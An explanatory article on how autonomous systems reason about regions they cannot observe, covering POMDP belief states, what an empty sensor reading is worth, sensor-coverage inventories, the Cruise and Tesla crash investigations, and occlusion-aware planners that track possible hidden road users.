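# How AI systems should act around what they know they cannot perceive

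## What a known blind spot is and what an empty observation proves

Robots, driverless cars and software agents must act in surroundings they only partly observe. Sensors have a limited range, objects block the view of other objects, and a remote computer may never report what it did with a request. A *known blind spot* is a part of the world's state that a system can identify as unobserved when it must act. Identifying the gap doesn't tell the system what is in it. For example, a car's software can calculate exactly which strip of pavement a van hides without knowing whether somebody is standing there.

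When a car nears a parked van, its cameras return nothing from the ground beyond the van, and a pedestrian could step out from there. Something close to this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) that a nine-year-old got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The Waymo braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so near a school at drop-off time. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no cause, so the crash illustrates the danger but doesn't establish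 that the car handled it badly.

A robot arm reaching behind a box has the same difficulty at closer range. In *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025), an arm has to reach past pipes to a shutoff valve at the back of a sink cabinet, while its planner treats part of the cabinet as unknown. A blind spot can also move with the robot. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (Hwang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that move an object without grasping it, where the object blocks the robot's view of whatever it might hit.

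The third case involves no sensor. A software agent (a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling other programs) sends a payment request, and the connection times out. The money may have moved and the confirmation been lost, or the request may never have arrived. The agent would get no reply either way, so the timeout doesn't show which happened.

A known blind spot differs from a gap that the system is unaware of. If mud covers half a camera lens and the software treats the dark half as empty road, it cannot allow for the gap because it does not register it. A known blind spot also differs from misreading something in plain view. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this kind of error with an office robot that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner.

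*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests language models in a game where all of these occur together. The agent sees only a 5×5 window of a larger grid, and some cells are marked "unresolved" until the agent uses energy to resolve them. Those are known blind spots. Random noise also makes some visible tiles look like something else, so the agent can be wrong about what it sees. Late in a long game, the agent's movements become less reliable while the map looks unchanged, and the agent has to infer this from its failures. With every difficulty active, the best success rate among five models was 50% on a 6×6 grid, 42% on 8×8 and 38% on 10×10. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 generation, and the combined scores do not isolate the effect of blind spots from that of the other difficulties.

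### Partial observability and the belief state

*Partial observability* is the condition of an agent whose observations do not fix the state of the world. The standard mathematical model of it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling and colleagues helped to bring into AI from operations research. It has six basic parts:

- $S$, the states. Each state describes everything relevant to the task, including whether a child is standing behind the van.
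- $A$, the actions open to the agent.
- $T$, the transition model: $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega$, the observations that the agent might receive.
- $O$, the observation model: $P(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- $R$, the reward: $R(s, a)$, a number for how good or bad it is to take action $a$ in state $s$.

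"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) adds a time horizon, a discount on later rewards and a starting belief $b_0$. The agent aims to maximise its expected total discounted reward.

Since the agent never receives the state itself, it works from a *belief state*: a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

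$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum on the right adjusts the old belief for what the action and the passage of time may have changed. The factor in front of it then raises the probability of the states that made the observation likely and lowers that of the others. The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

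Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of a robot in a row of four cells. The robot would recognise the third cell, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. It starts out equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten (otherwise it goes west), and does not see the goal. Its probabilities of being in each cell change from (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333) to (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). Before the observation, the move had put a third of the probability on the goal cell. Not seeing the goal removes that third and spreads it over the other cells, because the robot would have seen the goal if it were in the goal cell.

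An agent that acts as if the most probable state were true can choose badly, because it ignores how much doubt remains. In the Tiger problem, a textbook puzzle that Lauri and colleagues use, one of two doors hides a tiger (reward −100) and the other a treasure (+10). Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the door that probably hides the treasure has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two listens that agree, the most probable state is the same, but its probability is about 97% and the expected value of opening that door is about +6.7.

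*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model to software agents. An agent's actions include calls to outside tools, and a "turn off lights" command might work with probability 0.9 and change nothing with probability 0.1 because of network delay or a system error. In a robot with an explicit POMDP planner, the belief state is a set of numbers that an engineer can print out. The paper also gives its agents a belief state, but nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that it holds one as a proper probability distribution.

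### What "nothing detected" is worth

Suppose that a hazard is present with prior probability $p$, and that the sensor detects a present hazard with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the sensor detects nothing, the probability that the hazard is there anyway is

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{nothing detected}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 0.02, a pedestrian is about to step out on 200 of every 10,000 approaches to a parked van. A sensor with $d = 0.95$ misses 10 of those 200 pedestrians. It also detects nothing on the 9,800 approaches with nobody there. So a pedestrian is present on 10 of the 9,810 approaches where the sensor detects nothing, or about one in a thousand.

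| Detection probability $d$ | Pedestrians missed, out of 200 | All silent approaches | Probability of a pedestrian after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 9,810 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 9,900 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.020 |

The bottom row is the blind spot. A camera cannot see through the van, so $d$ is 0 and the probability after looking is still 0.02. "Nothing detected" is evidence only where detection was possible. In terms of the POMDP, the observation model gives the same probability of detecting nothing with or without a pedestrian, so the observation does not change the estimate. A program that stores both the top and bottom rows as "no obstacle" understates the danger behind the van by a factor of about twenty.

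False alarms change little at these values. If the sensor also fires on 5% of empty scenes, the remaining risk in the top row rises only from 0.00102 to 0.00107. The chance that the sensor has silently failed matters more. If that chance is 10%, $d$ falls from 0.95 to 0.855 and the remaining risk nearly triples, to 0.003.

When a system has good reason to think an object exists but doesn't know where it is, finding one place empty makes the other places *more* likely. Suppose a cup is equally likely to be in either of two cupboards. If a robot searches the left one with $d = 0.95$ and finds nothing, the probability that the cup is in the right one rises from 50% to about 95%. Similarly, a car that has detected a child walking towards a van and then finds the visible pavement empty should become more cautious around the van, because the child is now more likely to be behind it.

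The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, relied on this calculation. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) represented the possible crash sites as 75,000 weighted points. After each unsuccessful search, they multiplied each point's weight by $1 - d$, calculating $d$ separately for each point, and rescaled the weights to sum to 1. Unsearched points had $d = 0$, so their relative weight increased.

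One of those searches used two ships that listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's flight recorders. The team used earlier crashes to estimate that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving, and assumed that the ships' sensors had a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within range. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was 0.92 if they survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. Two sensors that fail from the same cause are little better than one, as are two cameras blocked by the same van. The team settled on 0.77, so every point within range of the ships' tracks kept 23% of its weight.

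The wreck was inside the area that the ships had covered. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery and got no signal, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed. The true $d$ would then have been 0, and the silence should not have lowered the probability that the wreck was at those points. The team doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed they had failed. The wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas, and the 2011 search found it after a week. Looking back, Stone and colleagues thought it would have been better to estimate the beacons' failure and the wreck's position jointly, so that each further silence could also count as evidence that the beacons had failed.

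A value of 0.77 was too high, but it left the right answer with some probability. A value of 1 would have reduced that probability to zero, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence could have raised it. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the aircraft if they had treated the covered area as ruled out.

### What makes an action conservative

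A *conservative* action is one that is acceptable in every state the evidence leaves open. Driving past the van at full speed is acceptable only if nobody is behind it. Slowing enough that the car could stop in time is acceptable either way. For the software agent, resending the payment is fine if the original request never arrived but causes a double charge if it did. Giving up may leave the bill unpaid. Checking the payment's status first is acceptable in both cases, if the service offers a way to do it.

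The definition leaves two decisions to people. With any $d$ below 1, the probability of the hazard never reaches zero, so someone must decide how low it has to fall before a state stops counting as open. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, because maximising expected reward does not settle that by itself. With the payoffs of the Tiger problem, an agent facing a 2% chance of the tiger would open the door and expect to gain 7.8. That may be sensible for treasure, but if the hazard is a child, the designer needs a far larger penalty or a separate limit on risk.

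Stopping is not always the conservative choice. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic signals dark across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before going on. Waymo had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests came in faster than the company could answer them. Some cars waited, and Waymo concedes that the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed, though this is its own account and it blames most of the gridlock on the outage. A stationary car in a junction can also hold up an ambulance, so stopping has to pass the same test as any other action.

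A builder first has to find the gap, because $d$ varies by place and time, and a mistake in it carries into every later calculation. The next step is to bound what the gap could hold, often with a *reachable set*: all the states that something could be in after a given time, given limits on how it can move. With those bounds the system can choose an action, and it can check or ask first if another look would raise $d$ and the drawbacks of looking are acceptable. The builder then has to test the system's self-knowledge by checking whether the $d$ it acts on matches what its sensors or tools could really have picked up. Stone and colleagues could question their 0.77 because they had written it down, whereas a language model may act on a similar figure without ever writing one down.

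## Finding out where a system's perception ends

An inventory of gaps lists the places and conditions in which a system's detection probability $d$ is low or zero. Engineers can identify many of these gaps without running the system, because they follow from where the sensors are or what a software interface provides. Other gaps appear while the system is running, so it needs some way to detect that its perception has got worse.

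### What a robot's sensors cover

For a robot, the desk work starts with a coverage drawing, which shows the machine from above and from the side with every sensor's field of view marked on it. The machine's own body cuts into those views. Suppose that a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) sits on a car's roof, 1.9 m above the road, and that the front edge of the bonnet is 2 m further forward and 0.9 m high. The lowest beam that clears the bonnet drops 1 m over those 2 m, so it meets the road 1.8 m beyond the bonnet. In general, if the sensor is at height $H$ and the edge is at height $e$ and horizontal distance $a$, an object of height $z$ below the edge disappears completely when it is closer to the edge than

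$$x = \frac{a\,(e - z)}{H - e}$$

A box 30 cm tall would be hidden from view within 1.2 m of this car's bonnet. Bumper cameras may cover part of that strip, but the space beneath the car stays out of view unless somebody mounts a sensor there. Because that gap is permanent, it belongs in the inventory before the car's first journey.

A drawing shows where $d$ must be zero, but it does not prove that $d$ is high elsewhere. A camera may cover a stretch of road 150 m away and still rarely detect a person in dark clothes there. The inventory therefore needs measured distances as well as angles.

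Once the robot moves among other objects, they block its view too, and the software has to work out the gaps again with every scan. The usual method is ray casting. The software divides the surroundings into cells and labels them all unknown. For each laser beam, it traces the line from the sensor to the point that reflected the beam, marks the cells along the line as free and the cell at the end as occupied, and leaves the cells beyond unchanged. After a scan past a parked van, the road between the sensor and the van is marked free, the van's near side is marked occupied, and a wedge behind the van is still unknown.

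A beam that never comes back may have crossed empty space to the limit of its range, or it may have struck glass or a dark, glossy surface that returned too little light to the sensor. If the software marks the whole line as free in both cases, it records unmeasured space as empty.

Many maps store each cell's probability $p$ of being occupied instead of a label, usually as the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. An unknown cell starts at 0, which corresponds to $p = 0.5$. A beam that ends in the cell might add 0.85, and a beam that passes through might subtract 0.41. One hit and two passes then give 0.03, or a probability of about 0.51. A cell that no beam has reached has almost the same value, but it could contain anything, while the conflicting readings may come from a wire fence. A map that also stores how many beams reached each cell, and when the last one did, distinguishes these cases. The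 time matters because a free cell can soon become occupied, since a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m in two seconds.

### What a software agent can read back

A software agent has no field of view to draw, but its builder can do the same exercise with its tools. For each tool that changes something, the builder writes down which later query would reveal the change, how long the change takes to show up, and what no query reveals. For an office assistant, part of the list might look like this:

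| Action | What the agent can read back | Delay | What it cannot read at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file on its own machine | The file's contents | Almost none | Whether another program had already loaded the old version |
| Send an email | The copy in the sent folder, and any bounce message | Seconds for the copy, sometimes days for a bounce | Whether the recipient understood it |
| Pay an invoice | The payment's status, if the provider offers a query for it | Seconds to days | The supplier's own accounts |
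| Change a record in a database with several copies | The record | Until the copies agree | Spreadsheets that colleagues exported earlier |
| Submit a web form that gives no confirmation | Nothing | None applies | Whether the form arrived |

The delay column is easy to neglect. If a provider takes a minute to list a new payment, an agent that checks after two seconds will find nothing whether or not the money moved. $d$ is then 0, as it is for a camera pointed at the van. Permissions can have the same effect, because some services return an empty list when the agent's account lacks the right to see the records. Documentation often leaves this out, so it is better for a builder to try each action in a test account, where the right answer is known, and measure how long the result takes to appear.

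### The Cruise collision

In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street because its software had not registered that she was underneath. The fullest account is a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), which contains a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. The woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had, and ran over her with its left front wheel. The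 Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car first detected her 38 seconds before it hit her, and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. After the Nissan struck her, the car tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. The software still detected that something was in the road ahead, and the car began to brake, but by then she was so close that only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still in the lidars' view.

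The software registered a collision and used tracking information from just before the impact to determine which side of the car had been hit. That information wrongly placed the woman beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane, out of the traffic. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off with the woman beneath it. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

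A camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. It stopped the car only because her body's resistance made the left rear wheel turn out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes, citing the Quinn Emanuel review, that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

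Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a routine that checks for broken components would not have exposed the problem. Better classification of the object would not have kept the car still either, because Cruise's collision rules already treated every unidentified object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. The software did not have the woman's current position and used an old, inaccurate one instead. If its map had included a cell for the space under the car, the software could have marked that cell unknown as soon as the car hit something and lost track of it.

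Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a similar rule that before the car moves again, there should be no doubt about where every vulnerable road user is, including whether one is under the vehicle. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. A short wait for them would probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis.

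Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data, and much of its published analysis is blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible. There is little reason to doubt the findings about the dragging, though, because they are damaging to Cruise and Cruise accepted them as consistent with its own analysis. The findings about the first impact are more contentious. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested full braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, but concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman takes the same figure as evidence that a computer driver with fast reactions could have stopped in time.

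### Gaps that open while the system is running

A coverage drawing shows what clean sensors can detect in clear air. But low sun can wash out a camera's image, fog and dust shorten its range, and dirt on the lens can hide part of the scene for hours. Software called a *degradation detector* has to detect these losses, estimate how much the system can still do, and warn the driver or slow the car early enough to help.

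A driving system can't tell whether it can see well from a lack of detections, because an empty road produces none in either fog or sunshine. It therefore has to measure visibility itself. It can check how far ahead the lane markings remain visible, or look for a smear that stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. A car with radar can also compare sensors. If the radar picks up a vehicle 100 m ahead and the camera does not, the camera may be failing. A car with only cameras has to infer the problem from images that fog or glare has already degraded. Some developers train a separate model to predict perception failures.

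To judge severity, a system needs levels that correspond to different actions. The Cruise filing sets out a scale of five:

| Level | What the car can still do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carry on working normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Finish its trip under stricter limits and return for repair |
| 3 | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Slow gradually to a stop, steering clear of places such as junctions |
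| 5 | Stop quickly in its lane |

The scale is useful because it ranks problems by the driving ability that remains. But Cruise defined these levels by malfunctions, which don't include fog or a person too close for the lidar to detect. The car was not in any degraded state just before the collision in San Francisco. A builder who borrows the scale would have to add lost visibility as a trigger.

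How early a system must give a warning depends on who has to react. Suppose a car with a driver-assistance system is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) towards a stopped lorry. Drivers take roughly 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to the research that Exponent reviewed. At 2.5 seconds, the car covers 75 m before the driver brakes. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 m, so the warning has to come at least 139 m before the lorry. If fog prevents the cameras from detecting the lorry until it is 80 m away, a warning at that point leaves only 5 m for braking, and the car hits the lorry at about 64 mph. To prevent the crash, the system would have to warn the driver about the fog before it could detect the lorry.

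If a very sensitive detector warns or brakes at every patch of haze, drivers may learn to ignore it or switch the system off. The developer has to choose a threshold, and changing it to remove false alarms can also make the detector miss more real losses of visibility.

### The Tesla investigation

US regulators are examining whether the degradation detection system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) fails in this way. FSD steers and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it, and it relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced the detection system through a software update.

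NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which listed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. At the time, the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then the case covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that closed the first stage, reported that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.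 Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to the regulator. Tesla estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes, had the cars been running it. In a second notice of the same title (2026), NHTSA opened the new stage, extended the inquiry to 3,203,754 vehicles, and raised concerns about the detector both in its original form and after the update. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

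Nine crashes among millions of cars cannot show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, because the notices do not include how far FSD drove in fog, glare or dust. NHTSA also believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

In July 2026 the agency followed up with 24 detailed requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla to break the detector's response into separate intervals:

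- from the moment something obscures the view to the moment the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over control
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

The letter also asked which conditions of reduced visibility the system "cannot recognize", and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A developer could use these questions as a template for an inventory of any camera-based system's limits. The answers distinguish a detector that is slow from one that has no category for the problem, which needs a different repair.

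Several questions concerned the driver. Even a timely alert is useless if the driver doesn't notice it, and in 2024 Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety.

Tesla says publicly that cameras are enough. In April 2025 it told investors that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA asked for the tests behind that claim and for an assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash. Its letter also quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its difficulties with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Glare is only one of the conditions in these crashes, and a better way of reading the camera sensor would not necessarily restore light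 that fog or dust has blocked.

NHTSA also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's argument isn't clear from its title alone. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, reports that Musk had written privately that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available at the time. This account is second-hand, drawn from earlier reporting.

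NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer. As of the July letter, the investigation was still open and the agency called the problem an "alleged defect". If it finds a safety defect and Tesla declines to issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

### Signs that an inventory is incomplete

Reviewers can check for some omissions before anybody gets hurt. A common one is a planner that treats unknown map cells as free. This can happen by accident, for example when a program fills a new map with zeros and zero also means "free", or when the planner only checks whether a cell is occupied. A reviewer can test for it by covering one of a car's sensors in simulation. If a large area becomes unknown but the car's planned path and speed stay the same, the planner is probably treating unknown cells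 as free. A reviewer can test a software agent similarly by removing its permission to read some records and seeing whether it reports that no such records exist.

Old readings mistaken for current ones are harder to spot, because the stored value was once correct. In the Cruise collision, the software used a track from before the impact to decide where the woman was afterwards. An agent makes a similar mistake if it checks an account balance at the start of a long task and relies on that figure an hour later. Every stored observation should include the time it was made and a limit on how long it remains valid. A tester can find readings without such a limit by freezing one sensor's output on its last frame and measuring how long the system keeps acting on it.

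The dates of the inventory's entries are also evidence of how the developer finds gaps. If most were added just after a crash or a complaint, the developer is learning of gaps through incidents. Cruise recalled its software on 7 November 2023, five weeks after the collision, because, according to NHTSA, the car might try to pull over after a crash "instead of remaining stationary". A drawing of the car would have been enough for someone to ask beforehand what would happen if a person were underneath. A developer also can't learn from incidents it doesn't record. Tesla's labelling problems suggest that it cannot reliably identify its own crashes in fog, so it may go on missing a gap even after cars have crashed because of it.

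## Working out what could be hidden

Once a system has found a region it cannot see, it needs to describe what might be there. Treating the region as empty is dangerous, but treating every spot in it as occupied can leave a car waiting at a junction indefinitely. A car's software can instead keep the complete set of possibilities, represent them with a few hypothetical road users, or assign a probability to each one. Keeping the complete set supports a guarantee against collisions if its assumptions are true, while probabilities give up that guarantee but can get a car past places where a worst-case planner would never move.

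### Tracking every possible road user

Suppose a car is approaching a junction and its sensors show that a side road is empty out to 25 m. Then a truck blocks the view. Cars on the side road go at most 15 m/s, and no driveway joins the empty stretch. A hidden car could have been just beyond the 25 m mark when the truck blocked the view, so it could be as close as 17.5 m after half a second and 10 m after one second. A planner without memory must assume that a car could be at the near end of the side road as soon as the truck blocks the view.

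Set-based tracking applies this reasoning to every lane and pavement at once:

1. Start with every state that a hidden road user could have. At first, that means every position on the map outside the car's field of view.
2. Move the set forward by one time step, adding every state that a road user could reach within the limits on speed, acceleration and traffic rules.
3. Delete the states that fall in space the car can now see is empty.
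4. Repeat with the next scan.

In slightly shortened notation, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, write steps 2 and 3 as

$$\mathcal{R}_{t+\Delta t} = \{\, g(y, a) \;:\; y \in s^{\text{env}}_t,\; a \in \mathcal{A}(y) \,\}$$

$$s^{\text{hid}}_{t+\Delta t} = \{\, y' \in \mathcal{R}_{t+\Delta t} \;:\; \text{Occ}(y') \notin \text{FoV}_{t+\Delta t} \,\}$$

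Here $y$ is a possible state of another road user, $\mathcal{A}(y)$ is the set of movements it can make, and $g$ gives the resulting state. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reachable set. The second line keeps only the states whose occupied space, $\text{Occ}(y')$, lies outside the field of view. The starting set $s^{\text{env}}$ includes both visible road users and possible hidden ones, so a cyclist who rides behind a truck moves into the hidden set instead of being dropped.

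In the side-road example, suppose that a gap opens after 1.5 seconds and the car briefly sees the first 18 m, all of it empty. The nearest possible hidden car is then:

| Time | View of the side road | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Empty out to 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| 0.5 s | Blocked | 17.5 m | 0 m |
| 1.0 s | Blocked | 10 m | 0 m |
| 1.5 s | Empty out to 18 m | 18 m | 18 m |
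| 2.0 s | Blocked | 10.5 m | 0 m |

Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) developed this form of sequential reasoning in *Foresee the Unseen*. Earlier trackers were narrower. For example, *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, by Wang, Burger and Stiller, confines hidden vehicles to the centre line of their lane. The 2022 method fills the whole unseen region with moving points, so a hidden vehicle of any size, at any angle, covers some of them. The drawback is that the planner also has to allow for obstacles too small to be real vehicles.

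A follow-up paper, *Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2024), tests what memory adds. In simulation, a car turns left at a junction where a building and a passing vehicle block its view. Without memory, the car stopped. A roadside sensor sharing its view made no difference, because the lane that mattered was hidden from the sensor too. With memory alone, the car only slowed down, and with both memory and the sensor it kept its target speed. Part of the gain came from a traffic rule that let the software rule out a hidden car behind the passing vehicle, because such a car would have had to drive backwards along its lane to get there.

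The same team then tried the method with three trucks on a closed Scania test track. One truck had to swing into the oncoming lane to make a right turn. A parked truck sent it a second view of the junction, and a construction truck drove past and blocked both trucks' view of the oncoming lane. The software correctly concluded that the lane behind the construction truck was still empty. When a message arrived late, the software expanded the areas that the sender hadn't seen by the distance traffic could have covered during the delay. It also allowed for a vehicle having entered the far end of the lane, which no recent message covered. This demonstration doesn't measure how often the method would fail in traffic.

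Memory may rule out less in ordinary traffic. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) sample possible hidden road users in the present and trace each one backwards. They discard it if every past they try would have taken it through space that the car had seen was empty. In eight scenes from Waymo's public driving data, extending the memory from 1 frame to 20 cut the number of surviving possibilities by 18% for vehicles and 22% for pedestrians. Because the method checks only a finite sample, it can miss a real possibility.

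### How a set goes wrong

The set keeps growing while the view is blocked. In the side-road example, it reaches the junction after 25 / 15 = 1.7 seconds, and from then on the planner with memory has no advantage over the one without. More generally, having seen that a stretch of length $D$ is empty helps for $D/v$ seconds if hidden traffic can move at speed $v$. The same 25 m would help for nearly 17 seconds if the hidden traffic were a person walking at 1.5 m/s, but for only 5 seconds if they were running at 5 m/s.

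A more detailed set grows more slowly but takes more computation. The software in both of Nyberg's studies tracks only positions, so it has to allow for a hidden car already being at full speed. Suppose the car detected a stationary vehicle just before the truck blocked the view. If that vehicle can accelerate at 3 m/s², it can move 1.5 m in the next second, but software that doesn't keep a record of its speed must allow for 15 m.

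The limits are assumptions about how people behave. *Share the Unseen* allows hidden vehicles to travel at up to 120% of the speed limit. If the limit on the side road is 15 m/s, the nearest hidden car in the set is 7 m away after one second. A car travelling at 20 m/s could be 5 m away, and the set would not include it. Assumptions about where people walk cause the same problem. *Share the Unseen* models pedestrians on pavements and crossings, so a tracker with that restriction would leave out the child in Santa Monica, who came out between two queuing cars. A tracker that assumed pedestrians obey signals would also leave out the woman in the Cruise collision, who was crossing against the signal.

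Loosening the limits on what could be hidden makes the set of possibilities safer but also larger. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced the driving rules known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, argues that a car must assume something about hidden objects or it will drive too defensively. It therefore defines when a hidden vehicle's speed counts as unreasonable. This definition may help decide who is to blame for a crash, but a speeding driver can still hit the car. Developers should therefore state who falls outside the set whenever they call a planner "provably safe".

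Step 3 of the loop carries another risk, because deleting a state amounts to setting its detection probability $d$ to 1. If a camera misses a pedestrian in plain view, the tracker removes them from the set and restores them only if hidden traffic could have reached that spot. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* assumes perfect perception within the car's line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the field of view by a small margin so that the tracker keeps doubtful areas near its edge. This helps with errors at the boundary of a shadow, but not when the camera misses a person in the middle of an open road.

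### Phantom agents

A *phantom agent* is an imagined road user that the software places in an unseen area so that the planner accounts for it. Phantom agents are easier to add to an existing planner than a set is, because the planner can already avoid individual vehicles and pedestrians. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) groups the connected hidden points in each lane and assumes one relevant phantom vehicle per group. Pedestrians need separate treatment because they can be anywhere.

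A phantom placed at the edge of the visible area and moving at top speed isn't always the most dangerous possibility. Suppose the edge is 10 m from a junction and the phantom moves at 15 m/s. It reaches the junction in 0.7 seconds, so a car that arrives after two seconds misses it. A real vehicle that started 30 m from the junction would arrive at the same moment as the car. Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues solve this in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner* by giving each phantom infinite length. Its front moves at the maximum speed and its body fills the path behind, so one object covers every hidden vehicle that could be following the same path.

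In *From Shadows to Safety*, Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz (2025) combine phantoms with the sequential tracking described above. They use several kinds of phantom, each with its own behaviour profile, so that the risk a car calculates depends on who might plausibly come out. They report that in simulation the combined method improved the car's awareness of hidden hazards and balanced early caution against traffic flow, but say it still needs real-world validation. The profiles' usefulness depends on which types the developer thought to include, so a planner whose phantom pedestrians all walk isn't prepared for one who runs.

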